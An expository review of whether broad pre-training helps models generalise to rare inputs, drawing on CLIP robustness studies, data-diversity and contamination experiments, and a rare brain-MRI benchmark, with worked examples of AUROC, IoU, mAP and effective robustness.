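# Broad pre-training and robustness to rare inputs: how tests with few outlier types overstate generalisation

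## What the claim is and how it is tested

A program that reads magnetic resonance (MRI) scans of the brain can score well in testing and still fail on a disease that the test never contained. Suppose a program found most of the tumours and strokes in its test, both conditions for which large collections of annotated scans exist. A hospital then gives it the scan of a 15-year-old boy with seizures and limb spasms, a case from Bercea's slides on *NOVA*, a collection of scans of rare brain diseases. The scan shows a loss of signal on both sides of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, where calcium has built up. This could be due to lack of oxygen at birth, carbon monoxide poisoning or underactive parathyroid glands. The program's score on tumours and strokes gives the hospital very little basis for predicting how the program will handle this scan.

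Developers now often build such programs on foundation models. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines these as large neural networks pre-trained on massive and diverse datasets and then adapted to many tasks. Pre-training is the first, general stage, in which the network learns from material such as web text and captioned images instead of examples of one task. Adaptation may take further training or only a written instruction. If the model gets no training examples from the task, researchers call the use zero-shot. Most of the models that matter for brain scans are vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. People place their hope in these models more because of the breadth of the pre-training data than its amount. Breadth means how many domains, concepts and styles the data covers, so a million photographs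 of cats are a lot of data with very little breadth. *NOVA* (Bercea, Li and colleagues, 2025) says that developers pre-train on large and diverse data because they expect the models to generalise broadly, including to medical images.

Researchers call data in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as some reference, usually the training data, and out-of-distribution if it does not. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) distinguish two changes in the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and categories Y. In covariate shift, P(X) changes but the categories stay the same, for example when the patient has a tumour but the scanner comes from another manufacturer. In semantic shift, P(Y) changes because a new category has appeared, and P(X) changes with it, since a new disease also alters the images. For a program whose only categories are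 tumour, stroke and healthy brain, the boy's scan is a semantic shift, and it is also a covariate shift if his hospital has an unusual scanner.

An outlier type is one kind of unusual input, such as one disease. The number of types in a test doesn't depend on the number of images, so ten thousand tumour scans can still be one type. Bercea counts one disease in BraTS, a standard collection of brain tumour scans, 14 to 25 disease classes in two well-known chest X-ray collections, 30 in a set called fastMRI+, and 281 in NOVA. Medicine has far more. In the same slides, Bercea gives figures of about 2,000 rare brain diseases and 15 to 20 million Americans with rare diseases. Such a set of categories, each rare but together a sizeable share of all cases, is called a long tail.

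### Generalising, flagging, and naming or locating

Discussions of robustness often treat three abilities as one. Generalisation means giving the right answer even when the input has shifted, such as recognising a tumour on a scan from an unfamiliar machine. Outlier detection means flagging an input as unfamiliar so that a person can check it. Naming or locating a rare thing means giving the diagnosis itself or drawing a box around the abnormal region.

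Generalisation and outlier detection can require opposite behaviour. Under covariate shift, the program should normally answer as usual. Yang, Zhou and colleagues hold that it should make no prediction when an input belongs to a category it does not have. A program that raised an alarm at every scan from a new machine would detect the shift perfectly but fail to generalise, though they accept that a designer may want that much caution in high-risk uses such as medical imaging. Research on the two has separated as a result. For example, *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review of detection methods, excludes generalisation from its scope.

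Flagging the boy's scan, diagnosing his disease and locating it on the image are separate tasks, and a model's score on one can be a poor guide to its score on another. Even for common diseases, the gap between diagnosis and location can be surprisingly large. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Brain MRI Anomaly Detection and Reasoning with ROI Rethink*, tested several models on a benchmark built from scans of tumours, strokes and healthy brains. Lingshu-32B, a medical vision-language model, scored 45.07% on diagnosis, as graded by another model, but only 4.19% on locating the abnormality. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a larger general-purpose model, scored 10.71% on diagnosis and 55.16% on locating.

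Still, the abilities are related. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes a study in which classifiers with higher accuracy on known categories were also better at handling unknown ones, across many architectures and training objectives. This correlation helps in choosing between models, but it is much less useful for predicting how often the chosen model will fail, because two scores can rise together across models even if one of them is low for every model.

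### Closed-set and open-set tests

A closed-set test has few possible categories, and the people who build or tune the model know them in advance. An open-set test may include categories they do not know about.

Whether a test is open depends on what the model's builders know. In a common academic test, researchers train a classifier on six of the ten handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, then check whether it rejects the other four as unknown. The four digits are new to the classifier, but the researchers know them and can adjust their method until it rejects those four in particular, so the test is open only for the model. Yang, Zhou and colleagues concede a similar limit in anomaly detection, the search for departures from a defined normal state. Its "open world" is usually only partly open, because a typical test covers, say, the defects of one product from one set of assembly lines.

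Tests in brain imaging also tend to use a few familiar types of anomaly. *Denoising Diffusion Models for Anomaly Localization in Medical Images* (2024) reports that researchers have traditionally applied anomaly detection to multiple sclerosis lesions and tumours, and that it is also useful for infarctions (tissue killed by a blocked blood supply). Developers of new methods therefore know fairly well what the test will contain.

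### Out of which distribution?

"Out-of-distribution" has a workable meaning for an ordinary classifier because we can compare inputs with its training set. This comparison is mostly not possible for foundation models. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, point out that developers often leave the pre-training data undisclosed or only partly documented, and that training runs through several stages with different data. An input can therefore resemble the data from one stage but not another. Their example is a programming request in an unusual format, which may resemble much of the pre-training text but nothing in the later instruction training. If the model fails on it, the cause is a failure to follow instructions rather than a lack of knowledge, which calls for a different remedy.

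One response is to define out-of-distribution relative to something other than the pre-training data. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) survey work on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and report that this work defines out-of-distribution by the class names the user supplies. If the user lists "cat" and "dog", a photograph of a zebra is out-of-distribution, however many zebras the pre-training data contained. This definition is clear and practical, but a good score under it is no evidence of how the model handles inputs that are new to it.

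Another response is to estimate the overlap between test images and training data. *OODBench* (2026), a test for vision-language models that draws on the public COCO photograph collection, measures how far its unusual images overlap in meaning with the training data of open models. It concludes, at 95% confidence, that the overlap is at most 5% for at least 90% of those models. Nobody outside the company can make this comparison for a closed model, so the benchmark needs a separate, more indirect argument for closed models.

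The boy's scan is out-of-distribution relative to a test of tumours and strokes. It is unclear whether it is also out-of-distribution relative to the pre-training data, since the NOVA cases come from Eurorad, a public teaching archive on the web. Bercea and colleagues acknowledge that the models they tested may have been trained on some of these cases, and therefore treat their results as an upper bound on zero-shot generalisation.

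### The measures

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a detector tells outliers from normal cases. The detector gives each input a score for strangeness, and AUROC is the probability that a random outlier gets a higher score than a random normal case. Scoring at random would give 50% on average. If two outliers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three normal scans score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the outlier scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%.

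AUROC covers all possible thresholds, but a hospital has to set its alarm at one. The false positive rate at 95% recall measures performance at a single threshold. Yang, Zhou and colleagues count normal cases as the positives, so they set the threshold at which the detector accepts 95% of normal scans, and the rate is the share of outliers that it also accepts. If it accepts 8 outliers out of 20, the rate is 40%, and lower is better. When outliers are counted as the positives instead, the same name refers to the share of normal cases that set off a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of the outliers.

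Localisation is scored using intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 10 by 10 units, one shifted sideways by 5, share 50 square units and cover 150, giving an IoU of 0.33. That counts as a hit at a threshold of 0.3 but a miss at 0.5. Experts also disagree about where an abnormality ends, so the looser threshold is less generous than it may seem. Bercea and colleagues merged two radiologists' boxes into one whenever their IoU exceeded 0.3.

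Mean average precision at that threshold, mAP@0.3, is based on ranking all of a model's boxes by its confidence in them. Precision at each point in the ranking is the share of boxes so far that are hits. Suppose the test images contain two abnormalities and the model draws three boxes, ranked hit, miss, hit. Precision is 1/1 at the first hit and 2/3 at the second, so the average is 0.83. If the model had never found the second abnormality, that abnormality would have counted as zero and the average would have been 0.5. When there are several categories, mAP is the mean of their average precisions.

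Implementations differ slightly. *GAZE* (2026), a system for reading rare brain scans, averages precision at eleven fixed levels of recall, which changes the example's 0.83 to 0.85. *GAZE* had to choose a formula because the NOVA evaluation code is not public. Small gaps between papers' scores therefore deserve little weight.

Top-1 and Top-5 accuracy apply to naming. If a model lists five diagnoses for each of ten patients, and the correct one comes first for two patients and anywhere in the list for four, its Top-1 accuracy is 20% and its Top-5 accuracy is 40%. Both scores depend heavily on the number of possible answers. *Dynamic Decision Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests locating, using a collection with three classes of tumour as the common case and the 281 diseases of NOVA as the long tail. If the task were diagnosis instead, five different guesses would include all three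 tumour classes and guarantee a Top-5 score of 100%, but would cover less than 2% of the diseases in NOVA.

*GAZE* notes that in the published NOVA baselines, the model received the correct written description of the image along with the patient's history. Their Top-1 and Top-5 figures therefore measure reasoning from an expert's description, and a model could do well on them without being able to read a scan.

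### The claim and its parts

Bercea and colleagues write that testing foundation models on a few common outlier types "silently collapses the evaluation back to a closed-set problem" and so hides failures on rare or novel conditions. They argue that a method trained only on healthy brains could in principle detect any disease, but a test with a fixed list of diseases gives a high score to any method that works on those diseases.

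The claim combines several ideas that could be true or false separately. One is the background expectation that broad pre-training helps a model generalise. Testing this means comparing how models with broad and narrow pre-training perform on shifted data, preferably after adjusting for their accuracy on ordinary data. The robustness that remains after this adjustment is known as effective robustness.

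A test with few outlier types inflates the score only if the model's performance differs between types and the tested types are among the easier ones. If a model did equally well on every disease, a test on three diseases would give the right score for 281. Common diseases may well be easier, but that has to be measured.

The last claim is that models do worse on rare cases. A clean test would compare the same model's results on common and rare diseases, with the same task, scoring and patient information. The headline comparisons in *NOVA* instead compare performance at locating abnormalities with results on everyday photographs, and performance at description and diagnosis with that of resident radiologists. These comparisons are good evidence that the benchmark is hard for the models. But neither uses common brain diseases as the baseline, so the paper's central claim is more a premise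 of its design than a result of its experiments.

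## Why broad pre-training is expected to generalise

People expect broad pre-training to help with unfamiliar inputs partly because of an argument about how varied data affects a model, and partly because of a 2021 result from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Researchers have tested parts of the argument, mostly on photographs of everyday objects and animals.

### The argument

A model trained on one collection can do well by learning shortcuts, which are patterns that hold only in that collection. If all the tumour scans come from one hospital and all the healthy scans from another, the model can tell them apart by which scanner made them, without learning anything about tumours. If a hundred hospitals each send both kinds of scan, the shortcut stops working and the model has to learn what a tumour looks like. But if each new hospital also sends only one kind, the model can memorise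 which scanner goes with which answer.

In *CLIP*, its 2021 post announcing the model of that name, OpenAI made the related conjecture that models disappoint in real use because developers optimise them for the benchmark. To check this, OpenAI fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's features using the training images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that is the standard test for image classifiers. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10%, but average accuracy on seven shifted test sets did not improve. This is good evidence that gains from narrow training don't carry over to other kinds of images. It doesn't test whether broad pre-training removes shortcuts, and that claim still rests on argument.

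Varied data should also give a model features that it can reuse. A model needs to pick up textures, parts and shapes to tell thousands of kinds of object apart, and many of these will be useful for tasks that nobody had in mind during training. More measurements support this step. OpenAI reports that simple classifiers built on the best CLIP model's features beat those built on the best public ImageNet model's features on 20 of 26 datasets.

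Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, tested whether what models learn in pre-training carries over to photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras. They pre-trained some models only on ImageNet's animals and others only on its inanimate objects, using about 600,000 images in each case. They then trained all the models further on the wildlife photographs (fine-tuning). On photographs from cameras in new places, the models pre-trained on objects were about as robust as those pre-trained on animals, and both were much more robust than models with no pre-training.

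However, encoding more features does not guarantee robustness. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) counted the distinct concepts that different models encode. Robust CLIP models encoded many, but so did CLIP models that were trained only on captioned ImageNet pictures and were not robust.

Finally, the more varied the training data, the more of the possible inputs lie close to some training example, where models tend to do better. OpenAI's CLIP learned to read text in images fairly well, but it recognised only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, against 99.75% for humans. OpenAI gives this as an example of poor generalisation to images that the pre-training data did not cover.

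Coverage is a weaker reason for optimism about rare diseases than the other two. A model that relies less on shortcuts, or has better features, might handle a scan unlike any in its training data. Coverage helps only when the training data includes similar cases, and even a very broad collection may contain almost no images of a particular rare disease. When similar cases are included, a high score may be partly due to the model having trained on them.

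### Effective robustness

A better classifier usually does better on shifted data too, so a test of broad pre-training has to separate robustness from general accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure for this, called effective robustness, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They tested 204 classifiers and compared each one's accuracy on ImageNet with its accuracy on several shifted test sets. For the 78 models trained on ImageNet with no special effort to make them robust, plotting one accuracy against the other gave points close to a line. The fit was almost perfect on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by nearly the same procedure as ImageNet's test set.

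Effective robustness is a model's height above this line:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁(f) and acc₂(f) are the accuracies of model f on the reference data and the shifted data, respectively. The function β gives the shifted accuracy we would expect from an ordinary model with the same reference accuracy. Taori and colleagues fit the line after converting each accuracy p to log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

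In the paper, model A scores 80% on the reference data and 75% on the shifted data, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is slightly better on the shifted data, but it is also much better on the reference data. If the line predicts shifted scores of 70% for ordinary models at A's reference level and 80% for those at B's, then A's effective robustness is 75 − 70 = 5 points and B's is 76 − 80 = −4 points.

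High effective robustness does not always make a model useful. A model that guesses at random does equally badly on both test sets, so its accuracy does not fall under the shift. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy when a developer applies a technique to a model. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Models trained to resist deliberately altered images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test built from video frames. But the technique lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 models on the shifted frames by 8.5 points on average, so it is a poor choice for most users.

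### The CLIP result

CLIP learns from images and the text that accompanies them on the web. In training, it is given an image and predicts which of 32,768 text snippets belongs to it. A user can then turn it into a classifier by supplying category names. If an image matches "a photo of a dog" better than "a photo of a cat", CLIP classifies it as a dog. The original models learned from 400 million images and needed none of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training examples.

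OpenAI compared CLIP with ResNet-101, a standard classifier trained on ImageNet. Both scored 76.2% on ImageNet itself, but their results on shifted data were very different:

| Test set | Contents | ResNet-101 | CLIP | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Original test photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, similar procedure | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
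| ObjectNet | Objects at odd angles and in odd settings | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet Rendition | Art and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ImageNet Adversarial | Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

If we assume ResNet-101 lies exactly on the line for ordinary models, CLIP's effective robustness is the difference between the two models' drops in accuracy. On ImageNetV2, for example, ResNet-101 lost 11.9 points and CLIP lost 6.1, so CLIP closed about half the gap. OpenAI claims more generally that CLIP closes the "robustness gap" by up to 75%.

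Accounts of the comparison differ. OpenAI's headline claim is that CLIP matched the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but the table uses ResNet-101, a deeper network. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a book on the field, adds that ResNet-101's training was stopped early, when it reached CLIP's accuracy. OpenAI's post does not mention early stopping. The difference matters little to the conclusion because the two models have the same ImageNet accuracy in both accounts.

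The largest difference in the table, on ImageNet Adversarial, is the least informative. The dataset's photographs were chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, so a close relative such as ResNet-101 was almost bound to do badly. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while scores rise sharply among more accurate models.

The original belief rested on a few tests. OpenAI averaged over seven shifted datasets, and its table shows five. All five use ImageNet's categories, so they test covariate shift and contain no new categories, such as a rare disease. Each dataset's score is also an average, which can hide failures on particular kinds of image. The results are strong evidence that CLIP can recognise a sketch of a dog, but much weaker evidence that it can recognise a disease that appears in few images of any kind.

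The size of the advantage also depends on the choice of reference data. Crabbé and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Shi and colleagues that added a second reference, YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned Flickr images. On that measure, no model, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the others. This is probably because a model trained on ImageNet is unusually good at ImageNet, so its drop on anything else looks large. Part of CLIP's lead would then reflect how narrow the ordinary models are. CLIP's 60% on sketches is still far better than 25%, whichever reference we use.

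The advantage also seems to be limited to certain kinds of shift. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) finds that CLIP models gain effective robustness on natural shifts, meaning sets of images that nobody has altered to make them harder. On the benchmark's other shifts, CLIP models generally did not improve on the corresponding standard models.

### What makes CLIP robust

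CLIP was trained on far more images than ordinary classifiers, and those images came from different sources. It also used text instead of category labels and had a different training objective. The comparison with ResNet-101 therefore could not isolate the effect of breadth.

The 2020 study by Taori and colleagues had already provided some evidence for breadth. It found that training on more diverse data was the only technique that improved robustness to several natural shifts, though the gains were small. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories, instead of the usual 1,000, gained 2.1 points of effective robustness. The amount of data did not reliably predict the gain. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million Google images scored −0.23 points, while another model trained on the same collection gained 1.1.

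Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) then tested the possible causes of CLIP's robustness one at a time in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. To isolate the effect of language, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one set of models on the images and text, as CLIP does, and another on the same images with ordinary category labels. At a given ImageNet accuracy, both sets had roughly the same accuracy on shifted test sets, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's models. Starting with OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

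A reverse experiment started from YFCC-15M, a dataset on which CLIP does become robust. The alternative model learned visual features from the images alone, then learned categories from the 11% of images whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet category name. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the same dataset. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's, although it had no language model.

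Fang and colleagues trained models on ImageNet alone using objectives like CLIP's, and found little or no effective robustness. The wording of the category descriptions didn't explain CLIP's robustness either. Some wordings raised effective robustness, but only because they made the model less accurate, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect.

Fang and colleagues cited two earlier studies, the first by Taori and colleagues, to rule out training-set size as an explanation for effective robustness. In both studies, training models on random subsets of the same data lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness.

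This leaves the distribution of the training images, which Fang and colleagues identify as the main cause. The evidence is good, because the same methods gave robust models on YFCC-15M and fragile ones on ImageNet. Crabbé and colleagues later found the same pattern across several model architectures and six pre-training collections. But besides being broader than ImageNet, YFCC-15M is messier, and its images were not picked to illustrate a fixed list of categories. Fang and colleagues showed that the choice of images matters, and diversity is their most plausible explanation.

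In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested breadth more directly by combining sources. They trained CLIP models on images from six web sources and evaluated them on four shifted versions of ImageNet. No source was best on all four. Images from Shutterstock, a stock-photo site, helped most with sketches, and images from Reddit helped most with ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2, all the sources gave the same trend. These results fit the idea of coverage, since a source seems to help most with the kinds of image it contains, but the study did not test that explanation.

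A model trained on two sources does not necessarily have the strengths of both. Nguyen and colleagues compared models trained on 15 million images from YFCC, 15 million from LAION (a large collection of captioned web images), and an even mixture of the same total size. The mixture gave robustness between those of the two sources. This remained true when they used all 30 million images, and varying the proportions moved the result smoothly from one source towards the other. They also derived this intermediate robustness in a simplified mathematical model of the problem.

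There is still a case for mixing sources, because most developers don't know which shift is coming and a mixture protects them from having chosen the worst source. A developer who did know would do best to train on the source that suits that shift. Protection from the worst choice is a much smaller benefit than people usually mean when they say that broad data generalises.

### Where the advantage disappears

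The clearest contrary result comes from Ramanujan and colleagues' work with iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife photographs with 182 animal species and about 130,000 training images. One test set has photographs from the training cameras on different days, and the other has photographs from cameras in new places. The score weights each species equally, so mistakes on rare animals count as much as mistakes on common ones.

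When scores on the two tests are plotted against each other, models trained only on iWildCam fall on one line, and models pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned fall on a higher one, which means they are much more robust. Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned several CLIP models, including OpenAI's originals, and found them all on the ImageNet line. The originals had learned from about 300 times as many images as ImageNet contains, from much more varied sources, so they should have been on a higher line if breadth were what mattered. Changing the CLIP training set could raise or lower a model's scores on both tests, but it only moved the model along the same line. Ramanujan and colleagues call these experiments preliminary.

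The more controlled experiments also count against breadth. With the total fixed at 60,000 images, using four times as many categories or four times as many images per category made no difference. Reducing the variety within each category, such as by including fewer breeds of dog, had no effect either. Quantity mattered most. Pre-training on 25,000 images already brought a clear gain, while 5,000 did no better than skipping pre-training.

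This can be reconciled with Fang and colleagues, who ruled out quantity, because the two papers measure different things. Fang and colleagues cite evidence about shrinking a model's training set without changing the source of its images, and they ask about CLIP without fine-tuning. Ramanujan and colleagues shrank the data for a first stage of training and measured robustness after a second. Even with two stages, the benefit of quantity must level off, or OpenAI's models would have ended up above the ImageNet line.

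Fine-tuning could remove CLIP's advantage by bringing shortcuts back. A wildlife camera usually stays in one place, so a model can learn to associate a species with the trees behind it, and that association fails at other locations. Crabbé and colleagues found that fine-tuning CLIP models on ImageNet made them less robust, although almost all of them kept a significant part of their advantage. Fine-tuning alone therefore may not explain why the whole advantage disappeared on iWildCam.

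The specialised domain could account for the rest. CLIP's advantage on sketches and artworks probably comes largely from the many sketches and artworks on the web. Photographs from automatic wildlife cameras are presumably much rarer there, so the extra breadth of CLIP's data may add little beyond what ImageNet already supplies. Ramanujan and colleagues similarly suggest that, beyond a certain level of diversity, further gains are negligible. They leave open why pre-training helps on iWildCam at all when it does not raise the line on some other datasets, such as the satellite image collection fMoW.

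Medical imaging can involve both a specialised domain and a second stage of training, as when a hospital fine-tunes a foundation model on its own scans. This is much like the iWildCam experiment. When researchers test a vision-language model zero-shot on rare brain scans, fine-tuning on the hospital's scans can't be the cause of its failures, but thin coverage of the domain in the pre-training data still could be.

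It is harder to say how far these findings apply to the models hospitals might use in 2026. Fang, Nguyen and their colleagues could isolate the effect of the data because they chose the training images themselves, usually no more than 15 million. Outsiders cannot add or remove data sources and rerun the experiments on current vision-language models, whose developers often do not disclose the pre-training data. They can test the finished model, but if it does well on an unusual input, they usually cannot tell whether broad pre-training was the reason.

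## Whether the models had already seen similar inputs

CLIP could get the same benchmark score for recognising sketches of dogs in either of two ways. It might extrapolate, applying what it learned from photographs to a kind of image that its training data did not contain. Or its training data might have contained many sketches, even though they are unusual in ImageNet.

If a model extrapolates well, a disease with five images in its training data should be only a little harder for it than an equally distinctive disease with 50,000, and a good score on some unusual types is a reason to trust the model on others. If the model instead depends on having seen similar inputs, its accuracy should be lower for types with fewer similar training examples.

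Some researchers have tested these predictions by removing images similar to the test images from the training data and retraining the model. Others have counted how often each concept occurs in the training data and compared the counts with accuracy. Much of this work uses versions of CLIP trained on LAION, because that dataset is public.

### Deleting the closest matches

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) put the question in the title of their paper, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* To measure similarity, they used a trained CLIP model to turn each image into a list of numbers, then took the cosine of the angle between two lists. The similarity of a test image t to a training set D is its similarity to the closest training image:

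s(t, D) = max s(t, x), over all images x in D

A test sketch's similarity to its closest match in LAION predicted CLIP's accuracy well. CLIP classified 35% of test sketches correctly when that similarity was 0.38, and up to 69% when LAION contained a near duplicate. About 3.1% of the test sketches had near duplicates in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set.

A sketch with no close match may be an odd sketch that is hard to recognise, so the correlation could not show whether close matches had helped CLIP. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore retrained CLIP after removing web images that were closer to the test images than ImageNet's training images are. They started with about 200 million deduplicated LAION images and added ImageNet's training set. For each test image, they found the closest ImageNet training image and deleted every LAION image that was closer. If the best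 ImageNet match for a sketch had a similarity of 0.6, for example, they deleted every LAION image whose similarity to the sketch was above 0.6.

Doing this for six test sets at once removed about 12 million images, or 6% of the total. The effect on accuracy was modest:

| Test set | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.66% | 68.05% |
| ImageNetV2 | 59.70% | 58.61% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 50.21% | 44.12% |
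| ImageNet Rendition | 72.90% | 67.88% |
| ImageNet Adversarial | 23.33% | 22.15% |
| ObjectNet | 43.99% | 44.39% |

When Mayilvahanan and colleagues deleted only the close matches to the sketches from the training data, CLIP's accuracy on sketches was 44.78%. An ordinary ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14%. Close matches therefore explain about 5 points of CLIP's original 36-point lead on sketches, and the researchers conclude that similarity alone does not account for CLIP's performance.

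The same study also found evidence less favourable to breadth. Deleting the 100 million LAION images least similar to the tests, half of the collection, left accuracy on the tests roughly unchanged. The deleted images presumably held much of the collection's variety, but they contributed almost nothing to the scores CLIP is known for.

### Deleting a whole style

Deleting the sketches that closely resembled test sketches left millions of other drawings in the training data. The 2023 paper acknowledges this and makes no claim about how CLIP would perform on a style it was never trained on. Its follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), tested that directly.

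The team labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous. Natural images keep fine texture, as photographs do, while renditions such as sketches, paintings and clip art simplify it. The team then trained classifiers to sort the whole collection. They made the classifiers strict enough that about 98% of the accepted images were labelled correctly, and discarded the doubtful cases. This left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed the two styles.

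CLIP trained only on photographs scored 17.81% on the cleaned rendition tests. When the team replaced 13 million of the photographs with renditions, keeping the total the same, the score rose to 40.78%. Training on a random sample of 57 million LAION images, with renditions at their usual rate, gave 39.58%. The first two models had similar accuracy on photographs, at 39.72% and 38.97%, so the photographs-only model was not worse in general. The relative drop in rendition accuracy from training only on photographs was about as large with 4 million training images as with 57 million, which suggests that more photographs would not have removed it.

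These results are compatible with the earlier ones. At least 6.4% of the images in the 2023 study's pruned collection were still renditions. A model trained on it could learn what dogs look like from photographs, learn how drawings differ from photographs from drawings of other things, and combine the two to recognise drawings of dogs. That is a real form of generalisation, but it requires training data with both photographs of dogs and drawings of other things.

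Even models that have seen a style and a category separately do not always generalise to the two together. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on data with a controlled variety of styles and controlled categories within each style. Variety of styles was essential for generalisation. But generalising to new categories in a partly familiar style could be harder than generalising to an entirely new style if the training data contained a poor selection of categories in the partly familiar one.

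The abstract of the 2024 paper overstates its results when it describes the generalisation of web-trained models as an illusion. A score of 17.81% is far above guessing. The photographs-only models were also as robust as ordinary LAION models on the shifted test sets that contain photographs, such as ObjectNet. Models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Broad data seems to reduce the number of examples a model needs to learn a new style, though it still needs some.

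### Contamination

Similar training data is a more serious problem when it includes the test cases themselves, which is called contamination. Developers usually check for this by searching the training data for close matches to the wording of test items. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, point out that such searches miss items with the same content in different words. They searched the post-training data of Olmo 3, a language model with public training data, for reworded benchmark items, and fine-tuned Olmo 3 and Qwen models on such items.

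Models trained on some of a benchmark's questions also improved on its other questions, but not on related benchmarks. Training on items that were only similar in topic brought no such gain. At realistic rates of contamination, training on reworded items could raise scores on the unseen questions about as much as training on exact copies. Deleting the leaked questions from a test is therefore not enough to correct the score, because training on them also raises scores on the remaining questions.

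Contamination, where test cases leak into the training data, makes a score too high whatever the model is used for, since real inputs will not be copies of the test. Ordinary coverage, such as having other sketches in the training data, is no defect in a model that people will use on sketches. It misleads only those who take the score as evidence about other unusual types of input. Contamination and coverage are hard to separate for rare diseases. If only a handful of cases of a disease are public, as may be true of some in NOVA, one published case could be both the test item and most of what the model learned about the disease.

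### Counting how often a concept occurs

In the sketch experiments, the training data included plenty of photographs of the test categories and lacked only the style of the test images. But with a rare disease, the category itself is scarce. To study this kind of scarcity, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets occurred in five pre-training collections. Their main counts included an image and its caption only if the caption named the concept and an automatic tagger also found it in the image.

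Across ten CLIP models, average accuracy on a concept rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its count f:

accuracy(f) ≈ a + b · log₁₀(f)

Here a is the accuracy the line gives for a concept with one image, and b is the percentage points gained each time the count grows tenfold. The averages below are for CLIP models with two sizes of image network, ViT-B-16 and the larger ViT-L-14. CC-12M is a collection of about 12 million captioned images. The first column shows how many times a concept occurred in the model's own training data.

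| Occurrences | CC-12M, ViT-B-16 | LAION-400M, ViT-B-16 | LAION-400M, ViT-L-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.48% | 51.77% | 60.44% |
| 1–10 | 25.59% | 52.09% | 58.87% |
| 10–100 | 32.07% | 57.12% | 62.43% |
| 100–1,000 | 45.65% | 61.32% | 67.63% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 57.06% | 70.73% | 76.65% |

For ViT-B-16 on LAION-400M, accuracy rises by 18.64 points over three tenfold steps, so b is about 6.2 points per step. For a concept with 50 images, raising accuracy by 6.2 points takes 450 more images. The next two gains of that size take another 4,500 and then 45,000. "Exponential data" in the title refers to this growth. The straight line is only an approximation, since accuracy rose by 9.4 points in the last step in the table and by between 4 and 5 in each of the other two.

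Udandarao and colleagues argue that "zero-shot" is a misleading name for this performance, because most of the test concepts appeared in the pre-training data. To check whether near copies alone explained the trend, they removed the 50 million LAION images closest to the test sets and retrained. Accuracy dropped substantially, but it still rose with the logarithm of a concept's pre-training count. The trend also appeared in models trained entirely on artificial images and captions.

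Their table also contains evidence for extrapolation. On concepts that occur one to ten times in the training data, the same network scores 26% when trained on CC-12M and 52% when trained on LAION-400M. The two groups contain different concepts, but those that are scarce even in LAION are probably rarer, so the comparison if anything understates LAION's advantage. A larger and broader collection seems to help even with concepts it barely contains. The network trained on LAION-400M does as well on concepts with a count of zero as on those with one to ten images. This could be further evidence of generalisation, but it could also be due to miscounting, because the researchers set the tagger to avoid false hits, which meant missing some real ones.

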